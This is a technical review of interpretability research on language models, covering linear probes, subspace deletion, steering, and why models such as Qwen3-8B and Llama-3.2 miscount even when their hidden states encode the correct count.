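A probe can also recover information that is present in the model but plays no part in its answer. Fadnavis and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days are between March 15 and June 22. The model got 42% of the questions right. At layer 1, a probe recovered the dates with an R² of 0.981. The probe predicts the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, which places December 31 next to January 1.

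To find out whether the model's answers depended on the directions that the probe reads, the researchers deleted them. Suppose the rows of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1. Replacing the hidden state x with

x − UᵀUx

removes everything that x contains along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Deleting the probe's directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from deleting random ones.

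The researchers then searched for directions that do matter, using a variant of a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Choose four random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space and make them perpendicular to one another.
2. Run the model on eight questions while deleting those four directions from the hidden state at layer 1.
3. Measure how much probability the model still gives to the correct answers.
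4. Adjust the four directions slightly so that deleting them does more damage, without changing the model's weights.
5. Repeat the process from step 2, for 400 steps in all.

Deleting the resulting four-dimensional subspace cut accuracy from 42% to 0%. (In the paper's formal description, the search reduces the model's error, but other passages describe a search for maximum damage, and only that fits the result.) Accuracy fell by 44 to 51 points in three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In a test of single-digit addition on Gemma 2 2B, deleting the probe's directions did not lower accuracy, while deleting the subspace found by the search lowered it by 68 points.

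Fadnavis and colleagues rely heavily on the angle of about 88° between the probe's directions and the searched subspace. Two random planes in 2,304 dimensions are 88.3° apart on average, so the angle shows only that the probe's directions and the subspace are no closer than expected by chance. The evidence that the model doesn't depend on the probe's directions has to come from the deletions.

That evidence is fairly good, since two methods designed to erase a concept more thoroughly also left accuracy within a point of where it started. The contents of the searched subspace are less clear, because the search finds whatever the model needs, for any reason. Deleting that subspace removed a component 19% as long as the hidden state, compared with 4% for four random directions, so the random deletions were a much milder test. Deleting the four directions along which the hidden states vary most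 lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, even though they weren't chosen for the damage this would do. However, the effect wasn't a general breakdown, because accuracy fell 10 points on questions about how many items remain after removing some but didn't change on simple addition and counting questions.

In the standard, more demanding version of the search, described in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a few coordinates of one hidden state into the other, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the calendar task, replacing the coordinates for June 22 with those for June 30 should change the answer from 99 days to 107, and just breaking the model would not count as success. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) warns that a flexible enough search can find a subspace that passes this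 test but isn't the mechanism the model uses, and reports only how far a learned subspace exceeds simpler baselines.

The calendar result has limited bearing on hidden answers because its probe decoded the dates given in the question, not the number of days between them. More fundamentally, an answer that a model has but fails to express will, almost by definition, have little effect on its output, so deleting that answer and seeing no change cannot show whether the model had computed it. The deletion test is better suited to checking whether the model relies on the probe's direction when it answers correctly.

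In some cases, models do use the information that a probe can decode. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, located subspaces that encode numerical facts about people and things, for questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. Changing the hidden states within those subspaces changed the models' answers. Whether a model uses decodable information therefore has to be tested separately for each task and probe.

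### Errors that a probe detects but steering does not fix

If a hidden state contains the information needed to correct an error, researchers may be able to make the model use that information. One common method is steering, in which researchers choose a direction v and a strength α, then add the fixed vector αv to the hidden state h while the model writes.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Ming Liu (2026) tried this on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Liu targeted errors that ought to be easy to fix, in which the model reasoned at length and reached a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly in at least six of ten samples. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a weak result because always guessing the more common type would be right 66.7% of the time. Another probe distinguished the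 same errors from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu calculated the direction from the average hidden state of the failed responses to that of the correct ones, and added it while the model answered 1,273 test questions. Other versions used the probe's weights, several layers at once, several directions, or hidden states from the end of the prompt. None of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy. Steering along the direction for each type of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and steering along the direction the types share lowered it by 12.1 points.

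The steering was strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in a closer check. Liu also tested the code by using it to steer the model's refusals, which worked. A likely explanation is that the error signal overlaps with something the model depends on. About 88% of the direction for these errors lies along the general direction that separates right responses from wrong ones, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made little difference. Liu notes that the direction might itself be necessary for correct reasoning, which would fit the data equally well. A small trained network that adjusted the hidden states non-linearly did slightly better than the fixed vectors, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104 for a gain of 2.8 points.

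Other attempts have had similar trouble. Liu cites a clinical triage study by Basu and colleagues (2026) in which hazards could be detected from the hidden states with an AUC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use the signal. Sun and colleagues used their probe to decide when to ask the model to redo a step of an arithmetic problem, without changing the hidden states. With the best wording of the request, the model fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps that the probe flagged. It also kept its answer on all 22 correct steps that the probe flagged by mistake.

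These failures don't show that the information is absent. A signal that an answer is wrong need not include the right answer, especially on an exam with several options. The signal may also come too late to help. At the end of the prompt, Liu's probe for the target errors was only 54% accurate, where chance is 50%, so the probe mostly detects something that forms while the model is responding. The signal can still indicate which answers to trust. Discarding the 40% of test answers that a correctness probe rated least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Using the probe to choose among ten responses raised accuracy by 5.3 points, although a simple majority vote raised it by 7.4.

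### A checklist for claims about hidden answers

A claim that a model has an answer it does not print is much stronger if it passes these checks:

1. Compare the probe with the model's answers on the same questions and by the same measure. Include the model's answers after worked examples and after fine-tuning on the probe's training data.
2. Use labels that are correct by construction, or have people or independent judges check them.
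3. Test the probe on kinds of question that were absent from its training data. Report its accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong, next to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.
4. Train the same probe on control labels, on early layers and on an untrained copy of the model.
5. Train rival classifiers on the text of the prompt and the answer, including simple features such as length.
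6. Check how much of the answer is already in the model's logits, as most of it was in Villuri and colleagues' yes-or-no task.
7. Choose an intervention that fits the causal claim. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses steering to test whether a direction can change the output, erasure to test whether it is necessary, and a swap-based search to estimate how few dimensions carry the effect. Compare each with random directions that change the hidden state by a similar amount, and check for damage on unrelated tasks.
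8. Separate error detection from knowledge of the answer. A probe that flags a wrong answer supports only the claim that the model's hidden states contain signs of error. To support the stronger claim, the probe has to identify the right answer or rank it above plausible alternatives.

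## Answers stored in directions that the output tokens do not read

A language model may have a correct count in its hidden states and still print the wrong number, because the output rows for the digits hardly respond to the count. Garcia argues that this is why Qwen3-8B gets counting questions wrong, such as how many cats a passage mentions. There is fairly good evidence that the probes for the count and the digit rows point in different directions, but weaker evidence that this causes the errors, partly because the model counts well in some settings where the directions are just as far apart.

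### How output rows can read a count

Suppose the last hidden state contains the count c along a direction u, and always contains the value 1 along a second direction, perpendicular to u. Let the output row for digit k have a component of k along u and −k²/2 along the second direction. The digit's logit is then

logit_k = k·c − k²/2

This equals c²/2 − (k − c)²/2. The first term is the same for every digit, so the digit nearest to c has the highest logit. The last column of the table shows what happens if the rows have no component along u.

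| Digit | Logit when c = 4 | Logit when c = 5 | Logit at any count, with no component along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | −8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | −12.5 |

Without a component along u, the model prints "1" whatever the count is, so it is right 11% of the time if the counts from 1 to 9 are equally common.

The components along u have to increase with the digit. If all nine rows had the same component, a higher count would raise all their logits by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same.

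A weak readout can still give the correct answer. If every component in the example were a hundred times smaller, the right digit would still lead, but by 0.005 instead of 0.5. It would lose only if something else in the hidden state changed the digits' logits by more than that. A count direction nearly perpendicular to the digit rows therefore makes errors likely but not certain.

### What the probes and the logit lens found

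Garcia generated 4,320 passages that mention an animal between one and twelve times, with similar animals as distractors, and asked a model for the number of mentions. Probes that predicted the count from the average hidden state at the tokens naming the animal had an R² of up to 0.997. Probes at the last token of the prompt had an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. In a test with counts from 1 to 9, rounding the probe's prediction gave the right count for 98.7% of the prompts. The model's answer was right for 13.7%, even when it was limited to the nine digits.

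The cosine between the probe's weights and the output rows of the number tokens averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the probe was hardly closer to the rows than chance. A probe for the token that the model was about to print had a cosine of about 0.10 with the output rows, so not every feature in a space with this many dimensions is so weakly aligned with them. Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B also had accurate count probes with cosines of at most 0.032.

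The logit lens shows that some information about the count does reach the digit tokens. At the last token of the prompt, it favoured the right number for 41.6% of 500 prompts at layer 26, its best layer, and for 38.6% at the last layer. For counts of 1 to 3, the figure reached about 73%.

Digits also have short output rows. A longer row produces larger logits from the same hidden state. The nine digit rows have an average length of 1.455, compared with 1.638 for the whole vocabulary and about 1.84 for the space and the newline. In all 600 test prompts, a non-digit token had the highest logit. The correct digit typically ranked 9th when the count was 1 and 93rd when the count was 9.

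To show how weak the digits are, Garcia also multiplied the output head by 10,000 random vectors and found that none of the nine digit tokens ranked first. This is weak evidence, because any nine tokens out of 151,936 would be expected to rank first less than once in 10,000 draws by chance.

### Why training might leave the count unread

Training adjusts the model to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss equals log Σ exp(w_j · h) − w_y · h, where y is the true token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Differentiating it with respect to one output row gives the change in that row after a simple gradient step:

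change in w_t = η (y_t − p_t) h

Here η is the learning rate, p_t is the probability the model gave to token t, and y_t is 1 if t came next and 0 otherwise. The update moves the true token's row towards the hidden state and every other row away from it. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) derives the same result.

The hidden states that come just before a "4" therefore shape the row for "4". Garcia points out that these mostly occur in dates, ordinals and numbered lists, where the hidden state need not contain a count of four things. Digits are common tokens, but they rarely follow a passage whose items the model has just counted.

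The explanation is plausible up to this point, but the formula does not support Garcia's further claim that the misalignment is a stable fixed point of training. Garcia argues that the gradient along the count direction u is about zero once the rows are perpendicular to it. But the change in a row along u is η(y_t − p_t)(u · h), and the row being perpendicular to u does not make any of these factors zero.

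A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a share q of all training positions require a count, that the counts 1 to 9 are equally common, and that the hidden state contains c along u. A model that cannot read the count gives each digit a probability of 1/9. Digit k comes next in one ninth of these contexts, always with c = k, and the average count over all of them is 5. The average change in row k along u, per training position, is then

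η q (k/9 − 5/9) = η q (k − 5)/9

The row for 9 moves up along u, the row for 1 moves down, and the row for 5 does not move. This is the increasing pattern that a correct readout needs, since subtracting 5 from every component does not affect the ranking. The pull is proportional to q, so it is small but nonzero if counting is rare. It stops only when the model's errors on each digit no longer depend on the count, which means that the rows now read the count.

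Other effects could still keep the rows close to perpendicular. In the other contexts, the hidden state may vary along u for unrelated reasons, and the resulting changes to the rows could outweigh a weak pull. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks a row by a fraction ηλ, the pull and the decay balance when the row's component along u is q(k − 5)/(9λ), as long as the model's predictions stay near 1/9. This component is small and grows with the share of counting contexts.

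Garcia's fine-tuning experiments are consistent with this explanation. Training the digit rows on sums such as "3+4=7" for 3,000 steps left their cosine with the count probe at about 0.01, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Training on counting prompts raised the cosine from 0.0074 to 0.0280, nearly a fourfold increase (the paper reports 3.2-fold), and accuracy rose to 51.5%. More digits in the training data helped only when they followed counts. The result does not distinguish a stable fixed point from a weak pull, because more counting examples would move the rows in either case.

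It does show that a model can get much better at counting while the cosine stays small. After the training on counting prompts, the model's accuracy had doubled, but the cosine was still below the 0.032 that Garcia treats as evidence of misalignment.

*Learning to Read Out* tested the role of learning speed by training four small models from scratch, three of which differed only in the learning rate of the output head. Early in training, a probe was better than the model's output at predicting how common the next token would be. This gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but not until step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. The final losses were nearly the same. In these models, at least, part of the gap existed because the output rows lagged behind the rest of the model.

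Some gaps between probe and output accuracy remain at the end of training. The final version of Pythia-6.9B chose the right verb form after simple subjects every time, but was right on only 63% of questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and 45% of the same questions with "smaller". Probes were right on all of these questions. But probes on the untrained model reached 86%, probably by learning a value for each number token, so the perfect score does not show that the trained model had compared the numbers.

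A grammar test in the same study used the same verbs as answer tokens in two sets of sentences. The model preferred the right verb form 91% of the time after openings like "The author that the senators admire", but only 75% of the time after openings like "The author that admires the senators", although probes were right in both cases. The rows of the answer tokens cannot explain this difference by themselves, so it must depend on the hidden state and how the rows interact with it.

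### Repairing the rows or the layers before them

If the digit rows do not read the count, changing them should help. Garcia retrained only the nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B (36,864 weights) and compared this with changes to earlier parts of the model. The main alternative was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Garcia applied LoRA in every layer to the attention queries, which help determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and to the values, which determine what information comes from that position.

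The table shows accuracy when the model could choose only among the digits 1 to 9, when it could choose any next token, and when it could write freely until it produced a number.

| Intervention | Digits only | Any next token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows made longer | not measured | 26.5% | not measured |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
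| LoRA on attention queries and values | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Probe's prediction, rounded | 98.7% | not measured | 96.0% |

(The 83.1% is an average over counting animals, counting characters and addition. When trained only on counting animals, the LoRA models were right 94.5% to 97.0% of the time.)

Lengthening all nine digit rows by the same factor can raise digits above spaces and newlines in the ranking without changing which digit ranks highest. In this experiment, the unmodified model was right 26.8% of the time when restricted to digits. Doubling the rows' length raised its accuracy with the full vocabulary from 0% to about that level, and tripling it brought no further gain. The short rows therefore explain why the model printed no digits, but not why its highest-ranked digit was usually wrong.

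Retraining the rows also changed their directions, and the model chose the right digit much more often. Shuffling the retrained rows among the digits brought accuracy down to chance or below the original level, so the gain depended on each digit having its own retrained row. On other tasks, the same repair raised digits-only accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting characters, from 57.7% to 99.2% for finding the length of a list, and from 93.3% to 100% for addition.

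The repair failed completely in free generation. Garcia attributes this to the model's tendency to start with other text, which the digit rows do not affect, but the repair must also have made digits less likely, perhaps because the fitting compared the digits only with one another. In one check, the unmodified model nearly always produced a digit within eight tokens and was right 25.5% of the time, while the repaired model never produced one. When Garcia blocked all non-digit tokens, the repaired model was right 59.2% of the time.

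LoRA left the output head unchanged, so the original digit rows can express the count once earlier layers are adjusted, as in Yuchi and colleagues' fine-tuning on number comparisons. The misalignment is between the hidden state and the output rows, so changing either one can remove it. Fixing the problem by changing the rows therefore does not show that the rows caused it.

Garcia nevertheless presents the change to queries and values as the one that corrects the readout, citing the rank of the correct digit in the logit lens at the last layer. Over three runs, this median rank went from about 56,000 to 1. But the ranks do not track accuracy when LoRA is applied to other parts of the model:

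| Part changed by LoRA (one run each) | Accuracy in free generation | Median rank of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 49.5% | 1 |
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| Values | 68.0% | 229 |
| MLPs | 96.0% | 3,384 |

The correct digit has the worst rank in the most accurate model and the best rank in the least accurate one. Garcia suggests that changing the MLPs improves the model without making the digit easier for the output head to read. This explanation is incomplete, because under greedy decoding a model that prints the right digit 96% of the time must rank that digit first when it prints it. The lens was presumably applied at a position where the model was not about to answer. The starting rank of 56,000 is also hard to reconcile with the ranks of 9 to 93 that the paper reports elsewhere for the unmodified model.

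Garcia's explanation for the 60% ceiling with the nine retrained rows is also doubtful. Garcia attributes the weak results to competition from spaces, newlines and other frequent tokens, but the digits-only test excludes those tokens, and the repaired model still did poorly on some counts. It was right for 92% of the passages with a count of 1 and 100% with a count of 2, but only 31% with a count of 7 and 72% with a count of 9.

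A more likely cause is the way the rows were fitted. In the worked example, 9 scores highest for any value above 8.5, while 7 does so only between 6.5 and 7.5, so small errors in the rows cause the most mistakes in the middle of the range. Fitting the same nine rows by a different method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 67.5%. In another test, a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states identified the digit every time. That classifier also has nine rows, plus a constant for each, so nine rows can be enough, at least on those prompts.

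### Where the diagnosis does and does not apply

Garcia looked for the same problem on two widely used benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-8B answered 70.2% of questions correctly, and retraining the rows for the answer letters lowered this to 55.6%. The probe directions for the letters had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with those rows, so the readout was already well aligned.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probes had an R² close to zero. The model works out these answers over several written steps, and before it starts writing there is no linearly readable answer for the output head to use. Retraining the digit rows raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 12.8%. The diagnosis therefore applies only to tasks that the model completes internally before its first output token.

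Even for counting, the result depends on how the question is phrased. Garcia wrote 540 prompts in more natural language, such as a description of dogs in a park followed by a question about how many there were. Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of these correctly, and using the probe instead raised accuracy to between 96% and 98%. The cosine between the count probe and the number tokens' rows was 0.015, about the same as on the synthetic passages. Since the model failed on the synthetic passages but not on the natural prompts, a cosine this small does not seem to be enough to cause counting errors.

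The two tests differed in format. For the natural prompts, the model answered as a chat assistant and could write up to 15 tokens, which may have let it convert the count into a form that the digit rows read. On synthetic prompts in chat format, its final answers were 91% correct, but its first token was the right digit only 22% of the time because it usually began with a marker that opens its reasoning. A cosine measured at the end of the prompt is therefore weak evidence about an answer that comes several tokens later.

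The model also seems to use different directions for counts in different formats. The probes for natural and synthetic prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.114. Digit rows retrained on natural prompts did not help on synthetic ones, and digit rows trained on synthetic prompts cut accuracy in chat format from 91% to 46%. If each format has its own count direction, each direction gets only a fraction of the training examples that involve counting, so the training signal to the digit rows is even weaker.

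### Does the misalignment cause the errors?

Some of the probes' accuracy may come from surface features of the passages. The probes already had an R² of 0.977 at the first layer, before the model could have done much counting. Passages with more cats contain more repetitions and differ in other ways that a single layer could detect. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an R² near zero, which rules out memorisation but not the use of such cues.

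Still, with the counts used here (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12), an R² of 0.977 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.58, so rounding the estimate would often give the wrong number. At an R² of 0.997, the typical error is about 0.21 and rounding nearly always works. The model's early layers therefore do seem to make the count much more precise, even if they start from surface cues.

A probe's weights also need not point in the direction along which the model writes the count. Suppose the hidden state is (c + 10n, n), where c is the count and n is an unrelated quantity. Changing the count changes only the first entry, so the model writes the count along (1, 0). The best probe has the weights (1, −10), because these cancel n and leave c. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.10, so an output row that pointed exactly along (1, 0) would be nearly perpendicular to the probe.

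Neuroscientists have the same problem when they interpret decoders of brain activity. One correction, used in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings. In the example above, this turns (1, −10) back into a multiple of (1, 0) if c and n are uncorrelated. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends a related approach for language models, predicting the hidden state from the property instead of the reverse.

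Garcia partly addressed this by trying other ways to find the count direction near the last layer. One method used differences between the average hidden states for different counts, which more directly estimate the direction in which the model writes the count. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.038 with the digit rows, which is about three times the chance level and slightly above the stated maximum of 0.032 for the main probes, but still small.

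The count may lie on a curve rather than along a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that a model represents the number of characters in a line of text as a curve within a six-dimensional subspace. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar, helix-like curve in Llama-3.1-8B. If counts of objects also lie on a curve, different digit rows could respond to different parts of it, and the cosine with a single direction would not show this.

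Comparing the probe with one row at a time can also understate the alignment, because the logit margin depends on the difference between two rows. Digit rows in Qwen3-8B have an average cosine of 0.735 with one another, so the difference between two rows is shorter than either row. If the count direction had cosines of 0.032 and −0.032 with two such rows, its cosine with their difference would be about 0.09.

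Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested all the answer rows together. They studied eleven tasks about the letters in a word, such as naming the last letter, in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each task, they trained a new probe on only the part of the last hidden state that lies in the span of the answer tokens' rows. No other part of that state can affect the ranking of the answers.

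That part contained a median of 7% of the squared differences between the average hidden states for different answers. This is small but well above the 0.6% or so that 26 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would contain. With three worked examples in the prompt, probes on this part were 12 percentage points more accurate than probes on random subspaces of the same size, but only 1.7 points more accurate than probes on the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Acharya and colleagues had found those directions without using the answer rows.

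This study also gives the broadest support for a link between misalignment and errors. The more accuracy a probe lost when restricted to the span of the answer rows, the further the accuracy of the model's own answers tended to fall below that of the full probe, with a correlation of 0.67. Acharya and colleagues warn that this does not establish a cause, and general task difficulty could produce both effects.

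Experiments that change the hidden state are more informative about causes. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters to count identical items, staying within the range that each model usually counts correctly. They found the direction that best predicts the count at the last token of the prompt, then changed the hidden state along it to represent a different count. The printed answer almost never changed. When they instead replaced the whole hidden state at the last layer with one from a prompt with a different count, the first token of the answer changed to match that count.

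Transferring only the component in the span of the answer tokens' output rows carried over the other prompt's answer in five of the six models. In the sixth, it changed the ranking of the digits as expected, but a non-digit token came first. Dai and Fan acknowledge that this part of the result is close to a mathematical necessity, because the answer tokens' logits depend only on that component.

The count direction could have changed the answer but did not, which weakens Garcia's argument. These models answered correctly, yet their output did not depend on the direction from which a probe could read the count, so they must have passed the count to the output in another form. A readable count in a direction that the output does not depend on therefore does not explain why a model miscounts, because it also occurs in models that count correctly.

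The pattern of wrong answers is another reason for doubt. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven chat models on the same lists of 3 to 15 items. Probes recovered the item count with 92% to 98% accuracy, while the models' answers were 30% to 89% correct. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it usually answered 12. Llama-3.1-70B tended to answer too low, and OLMo-2-32B favoured a few numbers in the middle of the range.

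In Qwen2.5-32B, some information about the count clearly reaches the output, but not precisely enough to separate 11 from 12. If the digit rows did not respond to the count at all, the wrong answers would not stay so close to the right ones. In the worked example, this looks more like rows with badly fitted constants than rows with no component along u. Ait Hou and colleagues decline to conclude that the output head uses the direction their probes found.

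They also saw the correct digit gain probability in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-32B and lose it later. This fits a rival explanation, in which late layers overwrite a correct count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports such overwriting in other models. Overwriting probably explains few of the errors that Garcia studied in Qwen3-8B, because the logit lens's accuracy fell by only three points between its peak and the last layer.

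## Correct answers overwritten in the last layers

A model can also begin to favor the correct output token, then lose the answer when a late layer pushes another token ahead of it. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh argues that small models miscount repeated words for this reason. The evidence is fairly good for one of the three models that failed, but there is no sign that the right number was ever ahead in the other two.

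### How one block turns "12" into "8"

Venkatesh asked five instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B printed 10, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B printed 8, and Llama-3.2-3B printed 14. Ten runs with different random seeds gave identical answers, but greedy decoding makes no random choices, so the runs amount to only one observation per prompt. Llama-3.2-1B printed 8 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, although the models' answers do increase for lists longer than about 30.

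To find where the 8 came from, Venkatesh applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt three times in each layer: before attention, after attention and after the MLP. Any change between consecutive readings comes from the block between them. If the MLP adds the vector f, the lead of "8" over "12" changes by (w_8 − w_12) · f, apart from the effect of normalisation. The table shows the highest-scoring number from 1 to 19 in the last layers of Llama-3.2-1B.

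| Layer | Before attention | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The MLP in layer 14, at 87.5% of the model's depth, changes the lens's top token from "12" to "8", both of which are wrong. The correct answer, "10", is among the top five tokens from layer 14 onward but never ranks first. Before layer 13, the top tokens are not numbers. The MLP makes the same change for a list of eight apples, where 8 is the correct answer.

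Llama-3.2-3B fits the description better. With ten apples, "14" becomes the top number in layer 22, "10" replaces it in layer 24, and the MLP in layer 26 of 28 restores "14", so a late block does push down the correct number. But the top number in the residual stream entering layer 26 is also "10" for lists of 11 and 12, and it is "6" for a list of 7 and "8" for a list of 9. It roughly follows the count but is correct for only one of the five lengths. With seven apples, the same MLP changes the wrong "6" to the correct "7".

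In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP in layer 24 of 28 settles the answer on "8". The lens can't show whether "10" ranked higher before that layer, because the model writes 10 as two tokens and the lens reads only one.

### What happens without the block

Venkatesh then replaced the MLP's output with zeros and, in the 3B model, also with its average on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B, unmodified | 1B, layer 14 MLP zeroed | 3B, layer 26 MLP zeroed | 3B, layer 26 MLP averaged |
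|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Removing the block never corrects a wrong answer from Llama-3.2-1B, and it makes the one right answer wrong. For lists of 9 to 11 items, the model still prints 8. The residual stream read "12" just before the missing block, so the remaining layers must be able to produce "8" without it. Venkatesh calls the block causally responsible for the failure, which is too strong for the ten-apple list.

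In the 3B model, zeroing the block also leaves the answer for ten apples at 14. Replacing the block's output with an average taken from lists of different words works much better, with three of the six answers right and the others off by one. Information about the length of the list must therefore reach the output by another route, and the block's usual output obscured it. However, the average itself may have influenced the answers, since the model normally answers 11 for ten different words and now also answers 11 for ten apples.

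### Commas, digits and rewording

Llama-3.2-3B counts ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the words. Replacing spaces with commas changes the layer 26 MLP's contribution to the lead of "14" over "10" from +1.75 to −4.13, so the MLP now raises "10" relative to "14". Commas do not help Llama-3.2-1B, and they make it print 14 for ten different words, which it counts correctly with spaces. The paper contradicts itself on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is right with commas in the main results but wrong in the later test of separators.

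The block's contribution alone doesn't decide the answer. When Venkatesh asked the 3B model how many times the word appears instead of telling it to count, the MLP still added 1.06 to the lead of "14", but the model printed 10. When the prompt said "tally", the lens showed "8" after layer 26, but the last two layers corrected the number and the model again printed 10.

When asked to count ten copies of an item, Llama-3.2-1B printed 8 for each of five words and letters. It printed 10 for the digits 1 and 0, and 9 for the digit 7. Venkatesh concludes that the error is specific to words. But every list in this test had ten items, so the test can't distinguish counting from a tendency to print 10 after any row of ones or zeros.

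### Do the probes read the count or the length?

The claim that these models have the right count rests on linear probes, which reached an R² above 0.99 from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Venkatesh used 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and predicted the count for each prompt with a probe fitted on the other 12. In a list made only of apples, the count equals the length of the list and determines the position of the last token, so the probes could have been detecting either length or position.

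The probe on the initial token vectors had an R² of −0.17, which Venkatesh takes as evidence that the count emerges during the computation. It is simply the score of a probe with no information. All 13 prompts end in the same token, so the vectors are identical and the best guess for the missing prompt is the average of the others, which gives

R² = 1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17

One layer of attention can change that without counting. If the last token spreads its attention evenly over the prompt, and the prompt has 30 tokens besides the apples, the apples get 3/33 of the attention when there are three and 15/45 when there are fifteen. This share rises smoothly with the length of the list, and a probe could easily convert it into a number when most of the test lengths fall between lengths it was trained on.

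In the middle layers, the probes were more precise for repeated words than for different words (typical errors of 0.09 to 0.25, compared with 0.29 to 0.52). Venkatesh infers that the model encodes the count most cleanly when it answers wrongly. A simpler explanation is that the repeated-word prompts differ from one another only in length, while the others also differ in content.

The control that would decide this is to vary the count, the length and the position separately, as in these prompts:

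| Prompt | Probe reads the count | Probe reads the list's length | Probe reads the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 apples and 4 pears | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 apples, with 4 extra words before the list | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Dai and Fan ran much of this control on their six larger models, using lists in which a target appears among distractors. New probes could decode count and length separately, along directions that were mostly close to perpendicular. But the probes fitted on lists of identical items did not transfer to the mixed lists, as one would expect if they had been decoding length. The new probes were also imprecise, giving the exact count in only 19% to 29% of trials. In three of the six models, the printed answers were exactly right more often than that.

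Qwen2.5-3B may also use length as a proxy for the count, since it still answered 10 when Venkatesh replaced one of the ten apples with a banana. This objection applies less to Garcia's passages because they vary the count, the distractors and the length independently.

### Counting letters

Letter counting avoids most of the problem, since two words of the same length can contain the same letter a different number of times. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Ayan Datta and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and balanced the correct answers across 1, 2 and 3. The base models were right about a third of the time, no better than chance. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

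Probes at the last token of the word predicted the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, for words that were not in the probes' training data. This figure is not directly comparable to the models' 33%, because the probes' task also included words without the letter, and rare letters had fewer possible counts. Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B makes its prediction, so part of the information had been lost before the last layers could suppress the count.

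Datta and colleagues measured suppression with the logit lens, tracking the probability of the printed answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 in the last attention block and 8 in the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the growth (7.5 points) came from the last MLP.

The gap can grow even when the correct answer gains probability. If a layer raises the wrong answer from 5% to 40% and the right one from 5% to 30%, the gap grows by 10 points while the right answer becomes six times as likely. The researchers also computed these curves only on trials that the model got wrong, where the gap must end above zero. A block that always pushes towards "1" would help on words that contain the counted letter once and do harm on the others, but only the harm would appear in a sample of errors.

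Their patching experiment is better evidence of suppression because it started from prompts on which the model favoured the right answer. They copied the output of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer from such a prompt into a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output away from the first prompt's answer by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. The head therefore pushes the output away from the correct answer even when the model gets it right. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and instruction-tuned models had similar patterns in their last layers.

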